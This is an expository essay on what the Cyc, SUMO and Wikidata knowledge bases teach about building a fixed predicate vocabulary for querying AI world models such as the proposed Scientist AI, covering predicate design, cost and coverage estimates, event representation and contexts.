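# Lessons from Cyc, SUMO and Wikidata for Formal Languages That Question AI World Models

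## Predicates, ontologies and the idea of questioning a world model

In computer science, an ontology is a formal list of categories and relations, with rules that constrain what they mean. Ontologies let machines store statements about the world and draw conclusions from them. Most cover one field, such as genes or shipping. Three projects set out to cover nearly everything: Cyc, which the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984; SUMO, the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology, which dates from 2001; and Wikidata, the public database behind Wikipedia, which opened in 2012. People chose the relations in all three by hand.

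AI safety researchers have a newer reason to study Cyc, SUMO and Wikidata. Some want to build a system that only answers questions about its world model, a learned representation of how the world is and how it changes. The questions could be written in English or in a formal language with a fixed predicate vocabulary. Such a vocabulary is a closed list of relations and categories that every question must use, and it grows only when someone deliberately adds to it. These projects are the largest attempts to draw up such a list, so their history is the obvious place to look for what goes wrong.

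### Predicates, axioms and queries

A predicate is a symbol for a property or relation. It forms a statement only when given arguments, the things it is about. If `bornIn` relates a person to their birthplace, then `bornIn(AdaLovelace, London)` is a true statement and `bornIn(AdaLovelace, Paris)` is a false one. A predicate's arity is the number of arguments it takes. `bornIn` has an arity of two, while "between" has an arity of three, as in Lenat's (1995) example in *CYC* of Austin lying between Dallas and San Antonio.

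Categories group things together: human, city, river. In logic a category behaves like a predicate with one argument, so `Human(AdaLovelace)` puts Ada Lovelace among the humans. An axiom is a statement entered as true that ties predicates and categories to one another, usually with variables where the names would go:

`if bornIn(x, y) and locatedIn(y, z), then bornIn(x, z)`

An axiom can state that anyone born in a place was also born in any larger place that contains it. Axioms greatly reduce the number of statements people have to enter by hand. In 1995 Cyc covered about a thousand occupations. Lenat's team entered a thousand rules like "Surgeons are doctors", plus one assertion (Cyc's name for any stored statement) that professions otherwise mostly don't overlap. Without that assertion, they would have needed another million rules such as "Surgeons are rarely masons".

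A query is a formula with a blank in it, and answering it means finding values for the blank that make the formula true. Suppose a store holds the axiom above and two facts, `bornIn(AdaLovelace, London)` and `locatedIn(London, England)`. The query `bornIn(?who, England)` matches no stored fact, but the axiom lets the program look for a place y where both `bornIn(?who, y)` and `locatedIn(y, England)` hold. London is in England and Ada Lovelace was born in London, so the program returns her name, although nobody entered that she was born in England. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Cyc and the Quest to Solve Common Sense Reasoning in AI*, Lenat said the point of predicate logic is that a mechanical procedure can derive the conclusions a person would draw from the same information.

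Alan Turing was born in London, but if nobody has entered that fact, a query for people born in London will omit him without any indication that someone is missing. A knowledge base of this kind returns only what people have entered and what follows from its axioms.

### The factory question and Scientist AI

Many questions worth asking have no stored answer. One example is "Did the factory's discharge harm people living downstream in 2025?" The evidence about the factory's waste water might include water samples, clinic records, a company press release calling the discharge harmless, and statements from residents who disagree. Whether the discharge did harm is a latent variable, which means that nobody observes it directly and somebody has to infer it.

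Scientist AI, proposed by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the non-profit he founded, is a machine that would do the inferring. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its core, the Predictor, as a network that takes a statement y and some context x and returns an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that y is true given x. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and the output is 0.05. The number approximates a Bayesian posterior, the degree of belief that a reasoner would reach by starting from broad assumptions and updating on all the training data. The press release would appear in that data as "the company said that the discharge was harmless", which is true whatever the river contains, and the Predictor would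 have to estimate the probability that the company was right. The designers hope the Predictor will be safe because they never reward it for what happens after people read its answers, so training gives it no incentive to distort them.

Questions about harm are an important part of the plan. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software has the Predictor estimate how much more likely the release would make a specified harm, and it withholds the answer if the increase passes a threshold. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) lists "Will taking this action cause harm to humans?" among the questions to put to such a system. The factory question is the same question about a past action.

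This is a design, and parts of it are still open. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for the step that sorts raw text into facts and claims, but not a finished algorithm.

The published design of Scientist AI takes questions in natural language, though its statements may also be in mathematics or code. Its only logical operators are "not" and "and", which apply to whole statements. For example, "the plant released solvent" and "the plant had a permit" can combine into "the plant released solvent and did not have a permit". The operators treat each statement as plain text, with no predicates or arguments for a program to work on. A statement could itself be a formula, but a fixed predicate vocabulary would be an addition to the published design.

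### Why anyone would want a formal language

An English sentence often has several readings. Lenat's examples from 1995 include "The box is in the pen", where the pen must be an enclosure, and "The pen is in the box", where it is probably for writing. In another pair, police arrested demonstrators "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated violence", and the verb determines who "they" are. Current language models handle these sentences without trouble, although Lenat thought that statistics could never settle such cases and that a machine would need hand-coded common sense first. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) counts natural language understanding among the original uses for Cyc on which AI has since made significant strides, much of it through neural networks. The case for a formal language can therefore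 no longer rest on resolving ambiguities like these.

It has to rest on sentences that context does not settle because the asker never decided what they meant. In the factory question, "harm" could mean illness, exposure above a legal limit, or a fisherman's lost income. The question also leaves open whether one victim is enough, and whether 2025 is the date of the discharge or of the harm, which matters if a cancer might take fifteen years to appear. Even a model that understands English as well as anyone cannot infer choices the asker never made.

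Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to have what they call semantic coverage, which means that it should not confidently rule out the intended reading, and that any leftover ambiguity should show up as uncertainty in the answer. This is better than a confident misreading, but it hides where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose the probability that the discharge exposed people to something is 0.9, and the probability that it made anyone ill is 0.1. A Predictor that gives the two readings equal weight returns 0.5. It would also return 0.5 if it interpreted the question correctly but had no information about the answer, and a reader could not tell from the number which had happened.

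Shifting readings also make trouble when the system breaks a question into parts. The Predictor can answer directly, or it can average over intermediate statements that a second component, the Explainer, proposes. The two routes ought to agree, and *Latent Coherence* (2026) identifies their agreement with the law of total probability. Under that law, the probability of an outcome is its probability in each possible case, weighted by how likely the case is, and added up. With one intermediate statement, which is either true or false, there are two cases:

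$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{solvent})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{solvent}) + P(\text{no solvent})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{no solvent})$$

Here "harm" is short for "the discharge harmed someone" and "solvent" for "the discharge contained solvent above the safe level". If the solvent has probability 0.3, and harm has probability 0.6 with it and 0.05 without it, then the overall probability of harm should be 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.215. A direct answer of 0.4 would mean that at least one of the numbers is wrong. But if "harmed" means illness in the direct estimate and exposure in the conditional ones, the totals can disagree even when every estimate is sound, which makes the check much less useful.

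Careful English would fix much of this. A lawyer might write "At least one person living within twenty kilometres downstream fell ill in 2025 who would not have fallen ill without the discharge", which rules out most of the readings. Chaudhri and colleagues even allow curated knowledge to be written in unambiguous natural language. So a formal vocabulary adds less than it first seems to, and I think its benefit is mostly reuse. A symbol such as `causesIllness` has one definition, which everyone who asks about illness uses. Axioms then let a program test answers against each other. If every poisoning is an illness, a program can tell that a Predictor is wrong to give poisoning a probability of 0.4 and illness 0.3, without any information about the river.

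A vocabulary has a coverage gap when it lacks a predicate that a question needs. If it has predicates for illness and death but none for lost income, nobody can use it to ask whether a fisherman lost income. People may be tempted to substitute the nearest available predicate, and if they forget that they did, they will mistake a precise answer to a different question for an answer to their own.

A symbol in a formal language can still be ambiguous. Chaudhri and colleagues give the example of "the bottle contains wine" and "the wine contains alcohol", where "contains" expresses two different relations. A single predicate `contains` would carry that ambiguity into the formal language, so somebody has to notice the difference and give each relation its own predicate. A trained model would then still have to learn what each predicate refers to.

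### Cyc, SUMO and Wikidata

Lenat and Mary Shepherd began Cyc in 1984 at MCC, an American research consortium, to give a machine the common sense that writers assume their readers have. "You have to be awake to eat" is a typical entry. *Why "AI" is Only Half the Answer* (Lenat, 2018) dates the founding of Cycorp, the company that has run Cyc since, to the end of 1994. Its staff write assertions in a logical language called CycL and file them in microtheories, which are named contexts where the assertions hold. For example, you can usually see other people's noses, but not in the context of total darkness. CycL also allows statements about statements, such as "Casey believes that Lara performed the patient examination". Cycorp says that Cyc now has more than 40,000 predicates, 1.5 million concepts and 25 million axioms, the product of four decades of paid work. It also says that CycL can express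 anything English can, but this claim is about the language's grammar, and the stock of predicates is a separate limit. Lenat died in 2023. Chaudhri and colleagues described the project as continuing in 2025, and Cycorp, based in Austin, Texas, advertises products for hospital operations and supply chains. In a 2025 essay quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025), Yuxi Liu concluded that Cyc had failed as a route to general intelligence. Gary Marcus, who was writing a paper with Lenat in the last year of Lenat's life, called it neither a success nor a failure.

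SUMO is far smaller than Cyc and entirely public. Ian Niles and Adam Pease presented it in 2001 as a candidate for a standard upper ontology, the most general layer of an ontology, with categories such as object, process and quantity, to which specialists could attach their own. The engineering association IEEE owns it, and Pease is its technical editor. According to the SUMO website, it has about 25,000 terms and 80,000 axioms, including its domain ontologies, which cover subjects from viruses and weather to hotels and weapons of mass destruction. The terms include categories as well as predicates, so the figure is not directly comparable with Cyc's 40,000. The editors write SUMO in a logical notation called SUO-KIF and supply translations for theorem provers, programs that search for proofs. They have also linked it to all of WordNet, a large lexical database of English, and offer examples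 for training machine-learning systems to turn sentences into logic.

Wikidata began in 2012 as a way to link Wikipedia articles in different languages, and it now stores structured facts for Wikipedia and its sister projects. Each entry, or item, connects to a value through a property, which is Wikidata's name for a predicate. *Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction* (Koutsiana, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the item *Ada Lovelace*, which the property *instance of* connects to the value *human*. Editors can add details, such as a start date, with qualifiers. Wikidata has about 24,000 active registered editors a month. They are volunteers, and they decide on new properties through public proposals and discussion. Wikidata had 117 million items in May 2025, according to the directory civictech.guide. *Announcing Wikidata Truthy Release 2025-11*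 (OpenLink Software, 2025) reports 12,783 distinct properties in a copy of the data from that November, though the count may include a few technical ones.

Wikidata's size is straining its query service. *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges* (Bluerasberry, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation finished splitting the service in two, moving the records of scholarly articles, about a third of the content, out of the main part. The query software has had no major update since 2015, and the foundation plans to replace it by mid-2027. Bluerasberry discloses working on a tool that the split disrupted.

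Provo (2022), in *Semantic Encyclopedias and Boolean Dreams*, contrasts Cyc's closed, top-down approach with the distributed, bottom-up approach of the Semantic Web, the movement for machine-readable web data to which Wikidata belongs. Ramanathan Guha worked on both. He helped create CycL, left Cyc in the mid-1990s and later helped design RDF, the web's standard format for subject-relation-object statements, in which Wikidata publishes its data. SUMO falls between the two approaches, since a handful of editors decide what goes in but anyone can download the text.

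These arrangements matter to anyone choosing a vocabulary for questioning an AI system, because outsiders will want to check what a predicate such as "harms" covers. They can read SUMO's axioms, and for Wikidata they can read both the property's page and the discussion that led to it. Cycorp keeps most of Cyc private. It once released a free version, OpenCyc, with only a small fraction of Cyc's contents, but by Provo's account that version has since disappeared.

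## Estimating how many predicates are needed and what they cost

Anyone putting the factory question into a fixed vocabulary has to guess early how many predicates it will take and how long each will take to write. Cyc is a good test of such guesses because Lenat's team published forecasts from the project's first year and kept reporting its size afterwards. The team's size forecasts were roughly right, but it underestimated the labour about tenfold. It also wrongly expected that this labour would bring Cyc to a point where it had enough knowledge to learn the rest by itself.

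### The encyclopedia plan

In 1985 Lenat, Mayank Prakash and Mary Shepherd planned to enter a one-volume desk encyclopedia by hand, together with the common sense behind it. Such an encyclopedia has about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long, which limited the task. The team would first encode 400 articles, each of a different type, then enter the rest by copying and editing existing entries. For Britannia metal, for example, they would copy the entry for pewter and change whatever differs between the two alloys. Lions and tigers counted as one type, since either could be a template for the other, but cheese and cheesemaking counted as two.

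Cyc stored its knowledge in frames at the time. A frame is a record for one concept, with labelled slots for its attributes, so a slot serves as a predicate. The team began with a three-sentence article on coke, the fuel, which describes it as hard, gray and porous. They gave coke a `hardness` slot with the value "high", then noticed while trying out test questions that coke is hard compared with coal but not with diamond. They replaced the slot with one for relative hardness, did the same for porosity, and later merged both into a general slot for relative magnitude. Every kind of slot and every concept used as a value also needed its own frame, so after one pass through the article they still had dozens of frames to write. They also had to add common sense, including some economics, because the article doesn't explain why anyone would turn coal into coke.

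Lenat and his colleagues had more trouble with "Grebes have small wings." The wings might be small in absolute size, small for an aquatic bird, or small relative to the rest of the grebe. The team found six readings and gave each its own slot. The encyclopedia meant the sixth, which compares the grebe's wing-to-body ratio with that of typical aquatic birds. Most of the six could be computed from others, which reduced the work, but someone still had to notice all of them.

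The Cyc team expected to have about 10,000 frames after the first 400 articles, or 25 per article. At that rate, 30,000 articles would need 750,000 frames, which would have made the plan hopeless, but the team was counting on the rate to fall. In late 1985 an average article required dozens of new common-sense frames, and they guessed that after a few thousand articles it would require 0.1. For example, by the time someone reached the article on panthers, work on the lion article would already have added nearly everything a reader needs to know about large predators. If the rate stayed high, they said, they would need new ways of organising the knowledge to stop it from exploding in size.

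They estimated the labour at one paragraph per person per day, which they called conservative, and about 150 person-years in total. At 2,000 working hours a year, the total works out to ten hours per article.

### Three routes to a million

Two years later Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, put the full size at under a million frames. Edward Feigenbaum was a Stanford computer scientist and a pioneer of expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules of thumb. They supported the number with three estimates:

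- The encyclopedia has 30,000 articles, and at 30 frames each that makes 900,000.
- Electronic Dictionary Research, a Japanese project, counted 200,000 words and allowed one frame per word in each of a few languages.
- Marvin Minsky, the MIT computer scientist, assumed that people store four lasting memories an hour. Over the roughly 200,000 hours between birth and age 21, that makes 800,000.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because each estimate multiplies two round numbers, at least one of which is a guess, and the estimates count different things: the contents of articles, words, and memories. Minsky's hours also include sleep. Counting only sixteen waking hours a day up to age 21 gives about 123,000 hours and lowers his total to about 490,000. Lenat and Feigenbaum also mentioned two methods that gave much larger numbers, one based on neurons and the other on the detail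 in mental images, but set them aside because nobody knew how to interpret them. In 1989 Lenat wrote that a six-year-old knows something like a billion things. A "thing" may be much smaller than a frame, but a thousandfold gap between two figures published two years apart suggests that the estimates were very uncertain.

Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed to settle the matter by building the knowledge base. They budgeted two person-centuries, $50 million and about a decade, which works out at 24 minutes of work and $50 per frame.

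None of the three estimates is specifically for predicates. A frame could stand for a relation, but also for pewter or a lion. According to Cycorp's current figures, predicates make up a little under 3 per cent of Cyc's concepts. Someone who only wants to ask questions needs the predicates and many of the categories, but can do without most of the other concepts.

### What Cyc became

Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, reported that Cyc had half a million entries and forecast 5 million by mid-1990 and 50 million by the end of 1994. Lenat expected that around then it would become cheaper to let Cyc read than to keep typing entries in, and gave 1 September 1994 as a tongue-in-cheek answer to the title's question.

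In 1989, Cyc's basic vocabulary seemed to be converging, so that each new fact took less work to add than the last. Lenat said that in a diverging system, people would use each other's terms to mean slightly different things, or enter existing knowledge again under another name. He thought Cyc's tools for catching both problems were working.

According to the 1995 report, Cyc had about 100,000 terms and a million handwritten axioms, which took a person-century of effort. The axiom count is a fiftieth of the 1989 forecast, but the two figures may not be comparable. The team had since moved from frames to a more expressive logical language, and the million excludes millions of further statements that Cyc had inferred and stored. Lenat also warned against reading much into the number of terms, because Cyc can build new terms from existing ones, such as `LiquidForm(nitrogen)`. The forecast for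 when Cyc would learn from text had moved to some time in the next ten years.

In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat spoke of "the doneness of Cyc" and said that most of what remained to be added belonged to particular fields such as finance or oncology. Cycorp's *Technology Overview* (2021) says that Cyc's 25 million rules and assertions took over 2,000 scientist-years and $250 million to build. Liu's essay, which Tsai quotes, gives totals of about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

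| Source | Items | Person-years | Time per item, at 2,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, 1985 | 30,000 articles | 150 | 10 hours |
| Forecast, 1987 | 1 million frames | 200 | 24 minutes |
| Report, 1995 | 1 million axioms | 100 | 12 minutes |
| Cycorp, 2021 | 25 million rules and assertions | 2,000 | 9.6 minutes |
| Liu, 2025 | 30 million assertions | 2,000 | 8 minutes |

The 1987 forecast of a million concepts was good for its time, since Cyc ended up with 1.5 million. But Cyc took ten times the forecast labour, four or five times the money, and more than three decades instead of one, and by Liu's account it never began teaching itself. This is a reason to take the size forecasts seriously but to distrust any plan whose budget depends on the vocabulary starting to extend itself.

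Lenat and Feigenbaum deliberately left open whether adding knowledge would get faster or slower as a knowledge base grows, because only experience could settle it. People spend longer finding the right existing concept to connect to, but they also have more entries to copy from. The totals suggest that these two effects nearly cancelled out. Between 1995 and 2021, Cyc gained about 24 million assertions from about 1,900 person-years of work, or 9.5 minutes per assertion, compared with 12 minutes in the first decade. That is a small improvement for a quarter of a century of better tools, and part of it may come from a change in what people were entering.

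### Eight minutes or eighty

Lenat estimated that entering a rule took about 80 minutes, including the time to work out what the rule should be, debug it and test it. At that speed, the first million axioms would have taken 667 person-years, but the project had spent only 100 by then. Thirty million assertions would have taken 20,000 person-years, ten times the project's total effort.

The most likely explanation is that most assertions aren't rules in the sense Lenat had in mind. "Surgeons are doctors" takes little time to write once `Surgeon` and `Doctor` are defined, and Cyc has many assertions like it. If a simple assertion takes one minute and a real rule takes 80, the average is 12 minutes when about 14 per cent of assertions are real rules, and 8 minutes when about 9 per cent are. Both shares are plausible. Any facts that programs loaded in bulk from other databases would lower the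 average further, since each takes a person less than a minute.

Other differences make the gap wider. The person-years include much more than entering knowledge. People had to write Cyc's specialised inference engines, which numbered over 1,100 by 2021, each with its own methods. The early years also included work in a representation that the team later abandoned. If the totals covered only the time people spent on the assertions that survive, the average would be below 8 minutes.

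The cost of Cyc is also hard to estimate. Cycorp says that $100 million of research money went into Cyc in the decade from the mid-1980s. Divided by the person-century of work in the 1995 report, that is $1 million per person-year, whereas the 2021 totals give $125,000. Either the early money paid for much besides people's time, or the 1995 report counted only some of the people. The cost per assertion is $7 on Liu's totals and $10 on Cycorp's, but both figures could be far off.

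*How Much Is a Triple?* (Paulheim, 2018) estimates the cost per triple, a single subject-relation-object statement, for several knowledge bases. The estimate for Cyc is $5.71, which is $120 million divided by 21 million assertions. For Freebase, a public database that Google bought and later closed, it is $2.25, based on the time Wikipedia's editors spend per sentence, priced at the American minimum wage. The estimates for knowledge bases that programs extract automatically, such as DBpedia, which takes its facts from Wikipedia's information boxes, are between 1 and 15 cents.

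The Freebase figure counts volunteers' work as if it were paid, so it measures effort rather than actual spending. The comparison also mixes different kinds of statement. A triple recording a city's population states one fact, while an axiom such as "every poisoning is an illness" covers any number of cases. Cyc's average is high partly because it contains more such axioms.

Most of the work on a question vocabulary is of that second kind, so the 80-minute figure is the safer one to plan with. Suppose each predicate needs ten rules to fix its meaning, which was Cyc's ratio of axioms to terms in 1995. A vocabulary of 500 predicates for pollution and health would then need 5,000 rules, which would take a little over three person-years to write. A vocabulary as large as Cyc's, with 40,000 predicates, would take about 270 person-years and cost about $33 million at Cycorp's average of $125,000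 per person-year. That is a lot for a research group but very little for a company that trains large AI models.

### How much of what people say fits

Those estimates assume somebody knows which 500 predicates to write. Even a finished vocabulary has gaps in coverage, and the totals don't show where they are.

Cycorp's answer is that a large enough base leaves only small gaps. One of its rules holds that narrowing a pipe raises the pressure upstream, and Cycorp reports using it for oil pipelines, blood vessels, traffic and drinking straws. When a client wanted an application for network security, Cycorp had to enlarge the knowledge base by only one ten-thousandth, because Cyc already knew about emails, viruses, operating systems and people with motives. A ten-thousandth of 25 million is 2,500 assertions, or under two person-years even at 80 minutes each. The example comes from a sales document,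 and a subject that Cyc knew less well would have cost more. The year Lenat called Cyc done, Lucid, a company that sold Cyc's technology, was adding new knowledge to it for the Cleveland Clinic, so that doctors could type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window." (A pericardial window is an operation to drain fluid from around the heart.)

For the factory, a general base of this kind would probably have predicates for flowing, containing, owning and causing, but would be much less likely to have one for the concentration at which a particular solvent damages the liver.

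Gashteovski and colleagues (2020), in *On Aligning OpenIE Extractions with Knowledge Bases*, tested coverage from the other direction, starting from text. They used OPIEC, a collection of triples that a program extracted from English Wikipedia. The program names each relation with the text's own wording instead of choosing from a fixed list. For pairs of things that both OPIEC and DBpedia connect, the researchers judged whether the relation in the text carried the same information as DBpedia's. They then checked whether OPIEC triples in general could be expressed in DBpedia's vocabulary at all.

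Often no single DBpedia fact could express the text, because the text was more specific than any relation on DBpedia's list. A formula combining several facts could still express a sizeable share of these cases. For example, a vocabulary without a predicate for "maternal grandfather" can still express the relation by saying that x is the father of someone who is the mother of y. A builder who counts only one-to-one matches will therefore overestimate how much the vocabulary cannot express.

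Gashteovski and colleagues used a favourable case, since DBpedia and OPIEC both come from Wikipedia and so cover much the same subjects. A collection of clinic records and residents' complaints would be a harder test and closer to the factory question. Being able to express a relation also doesn't help much if the formula is too long for anyone to think of writing.

Wikidata's total property count is misleading. About three quarters of its nearly 13,000 properties are identifiers that link an item to its record in an outside database, such as a film's page on IMDb or a person's entry in a library catalogue. These help join databases but are nearly useless for asking what happened to anyone. Without them, Wikidata has perhaps three or four thousand properties that describe the world, fewer than a tenth of the number of predicates in Cyc.

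Wikidata's properties are also used very unevenly. *Instance of* appears on almost every item, and *cites work*, which links publications, accounts for hundreds of millions of statements. Thousands of other properties are rarely used. Keeping only the common properties would preserve nearly all of the statements, because most are about things like citations, but it could leave no way to express most of the questions anyone wants to ask. *Has cause* and *medical condition* are the properties closest to the factory question, and both appear in far fewer statements than *cites work*.

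How often people use a predicate to record facts is a poor guide to how often they will need it to ask something. A better test is to collect real questions from the people who will use the system and try to write each one in the draft vocabulary. The share that fails estimates the coverage gap, and the failures show which predicates to add. If new questions keep requiring new predicates at the same rate, the vocabulary is not converging, which is the warning sign that Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd described in 1985. Some questions will fail even though all the predicates exist, so someone has to check each failure before attributing it to the vocabulary.

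### Letting a language model write the statements

Writing down facts has since become far cheaper. GPTKB is a knowledge base generated entirely by a language model. Its builders prompted the model for facts, in the form of triples, about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then about every new name in its answers, and so on. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with 100 million triples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which cost about $14,000. That is around a seventieth of a cent per triple, at least 50,000 times cheaper than an assertion in Cyc.

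GPTKB gave the model no fixed vocabulary, so the model made up its own relation names. This removes ordinary coverage gaps, because the model never has to force a fact into a predicate that doesn't fit. It also brings back, at very large scale, the two kinds of divergence that Lenat worried about in 1989. The model might write `causeOfDeath` for one person, `diedOf` for another and `deathCause` for a third, and a query that uses one of them will miss the other two. Or it might use `affectedBy` both for a town that suffered a flood and for a painter who admired Cézanne. GPTKB needed a separate step to merge relations and entities that appeared under several names.

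Predicates with nearly synonymous names are easy to merge, but `harmedBy`, `exposedTo` and `sickenedBy` are harder. If a program merges them because they appear in similar sentences, it loses the distinction that the factory question depends on. Keeping them separate means the asker has to guess which one the model used in a given case. Someone has to decide which distinctions matter, based on what the questions are for.

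A knowledge base like GPTKB records one model's output. It can show which relations the model tends to use, which could help in drafting a vocabulary. But if its triples agree with the same model's answers to questions, that is not evidence that either is true.

A model can draft axioms as easily as facts, which removes the typing from the 80 minutes per rule. But much of that time went into working out what the rule should be and testing it, and people still have to do some of this to trust the result. If a model drafted all 400,000 rules for a vocabulary as large as Cyc's, and a reviewer spent five minutes on each, the reviewing would take about 17 person-years. That is a sixteenth of the time needed to write them by hand, assuming five minutes is long enough to notice problems such as "small" having six meanings.

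## Choosing the form of a predicate

Before a person or a language model can write rules for a predicate, someone has to decide how many arguments it takes, whether it can apply to other statements, and where users put details such as dates and sources. Every stored statement depends on these choices, so changing them later takes a lot of work. Cyc's team changed several of them anyway, and its reasons are useful to anyone starting a vocabulary now.

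### How many arguments

Suppose a designer wants to record that John gave Mary a book. The obvious predicate has three arguments, for the giver, the recipient and the gift:

`gives(John, Mary, Book1)`

A three-argument `gives` has no place for a date, so it can't record that the giving happened in August. A predicate normally has the same arity everywhere. Cyc declares it with an assertion such as `(arity likes-Generic 2)`, and *A Brief Introduction to the OpenCyc Ontology* (Forbus, 2019) explains that arity statements hold in every context. The designer could redefine `gives` with four arguments, but all the old statements would then have one too few. Adding the place later would make the existing statements invalid again.

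Another option is to write a separate predicate for each combination of details. With three optional details (date, place and motive), the designer needs 2³ = 8 predicates and twelve axioms to connect them, such as "if x gave y to z on date d, then x gave y to z". With ten optional details, the designer needs 1,024 predicates and 5,120 axioms.

The philosopher Donald Davidson proposed a better solution in 1967, and both Cyc and SUMO use it. The designer treats the event itself as an object and gives each participant or detail its own two-place predicate:

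```
isa(Giving1, Giving)
giver(Giving1, John)
recipient(Giving1, Mary)
gift(Giving1, Book1)
date(Giving1, August2025)
```

Anyone can add a place or a motive later without changing the existing statements. The connecting axioms also become unnecessary, because "John gave Mary a book in August" is a list of statements joined by "and", and the full list implies the same list without the date.

*An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc* (Matuszek, Cabral et al., 2006) uses three events to represent Martin Luther burning a papal document in Wittenberg in 1520. The first is the gathering, with a date, a place and at least forty students attending. The second, which is part of the first, is the burning of the paper. The third is an unnamed action by Luther that caused the burning, perhaps throwing the paper into a fire. The paper also specifies that the fire destroyed one copy, because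 otherwise Cyc could conclude that the papal document no longer existed in any form.

The factory question divides in the same way. The discharge, a resident's exposure and the resident's illness are separate events, each with its own date, and a predicate such as `causes` links them. The asker has to attach "2025" to one of these events.

Treating events as objects has drawbacks. One statement becomes four or five, and queries get longer too. People using the three-place `gives` had to name a recipient, but they can leave the `recipient` line out of an event. Cyc has extra assertions to deal with this. One requires every social gathering to have attendees, and another marks the gathering's date as something the person entering the data should probably supply.

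Events are also hard to count. If the factory released solvent every weekday for six months, one person might enter a single discharge and another might enter 130. A query that counts discharges would give very different answers for the same river, depending on who entered the data.

Some predicates don't need any of this. There is no reason to ask when or with what motive Austin lies between Dallas and San Antonio, so `between` can keep its three arguments. According to Cycorp (2021), CycL arities are usually no higher than five. If it makes sense to ask when, where and how about a draft predicate, it probably describes an event.

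Wikidata takes a middle course. Its statements have two places, as in *Marie Curie*, *spouse*, *Pierre Curie*. Qualifiers, such as a start date of 1895, add much of the detail that an event would put in extra lines. A qualifier can't have qualifiers of its own, so an editor who wants to record who came to the wedding and where each guest sat needs a separate item for the wedding.

Leaving out a qualifier is also riskier than leaving out a line about an event. For example, Wikidata editors can attach the qualifier *nature of statement* with the value *allegedly*, and a query that ignores qualifiers will then return the allegation as a fact.

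### Frames or logic

An event with labelled roles looks a lot like one of Cyc's early frames, in which each slot was in effect a two-place predicate. If events turn everything into two-place predicates, it isn't obvious why Cyc gave up frames.

Lenat listed five kinds of statement that frames handled awkwardly. Relations of three or more terms were one of them, and events solve most of that problem. The other four are harder:

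- beliefs and wishes, such as "Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize";
- quantifiers, meaning words like "every" and "some", as in "Every married person married someone";
- statements about other statements, such as a note that an expert entered most of the rules about meningitis in 1975;
- statements that hold only in a context, such as the rule that people in conversation needn't make eye contact while driving.

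The content of a belief is a whole statement with its own structure, so it doesn't fit in a slot. In "The company believes that the discharge harmed nobody", a program has to read "nobody" as part of the belief to work out that the company disagrees with a resident who claims the discharge made them ill.

Quantifiers fail for a different reason. Every married person has a spouse, but there is no single value to put in the slot. Even when a frame can hold something like "some person", it can't easily show the order of the quantifiers, and the order changes the meaning. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, compare "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother". In logic these are:

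$$\exists x\,\forall y\,(\text{Swede}(y) \rightarrow \text{King}(x,y))$$

$$\forall y\,(\text{Swede}(y) \rightarrow \exists x\,\text{Mother}(x,y))$$

The first formula means that one x is king of every Swede. In the second, each Swede can have a different mother. "Some chemical harmed every household" has the same two readings, and the choice between them could determine whether we conclude that the river has one source of pollution or twenty.

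By the late 1980s the team had moved to CycL, which is predicate calculus with higher-order extensions. In first-order logic, variables stand only for things, such as people or rivers, but in CycL they can also stand for predicates and whole sentences, which saves repetition. For example, the assertion `(arg1Isa biologicalMother Animal)` requires the first argument of `biologicalMother` to be an animal. A single axiom, with a variable in place of the predicate, gives `arg1Isa` its meaning for every predicate in Cyc.

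The change also removed a small nuisance of frame systems, in which someone has to decide whether "the factory discharges into the river" belongs in the factory's record or the river's. *The Cyc Knowledge Base*, an old description of the project, calls Cyc "a sea of assertions", in which no assertion is more about one of its terms than another.

Wikidata uses a form close to the frames of early Cyc, and Lenat and Marcus also compare frames to today's knowledge graphs. This form is reasonable for storing facts about Ada Lovelace, but questions about harm need more. They nearly always contain "someone" or "anyone", and the evidence includes press releases and complaints, which a vocabulary can record accurately only with statements about statements.

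### Context

Most everyday knowledge holds only under conditions that people leave unstated. Microtheories let Cyc's staff state such conditions once for a whole group of assertions, so that everything in a microtheory for 2023 can omit the date. Microtheories can also inherit from one another. For example, `(genlMt FolkPsychologyMt HumanActivitiesMt)` makes the more than 2,000 facts in `HumanActivitiesMt` available in `FolkPsychologyMt`. Because separate microtheories can contradict each other, Cyc can name several Jedi in the context of Star Wars and still answer that there are none in the real world.

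According to Lenat, when you import an assertion into another context, you have to add any of its assumptions that the new context doesn't share. For example, the rule that you can usually see people's noses assumes adequate light. In the context of total darkness, it becomes "if there is adequate light, you can usually see people's noses", which is true but never applies.

Suppose an investigator's notes on the factory include a company microtheory with the assertion "the discharge is harmless" and the assumption "the treatment plant is working". When the investigator imports the assertion into another context, it becomes "if the treatment plant is working, the discharge is harmless", and the investigator knows to check the plant. If nobody listed the assumption, the assertion enters the new context without it and looks unconditional.

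Descriptions of Cyc disagree about whether an assertion can belong to several microtheories. Lenat wrote in 1995 that each assertion goes into "one or more" contexts, while Cycorp's glossary entry *Microtheory* puts each one in exactly one. The difference is mostly about what counts as an assertion. Cycorp's glossary entry *Assertion* defines it as a sentence together with a truth value and a microtheory, so the same sentence can occur in two microtheories but counts as two assertions.

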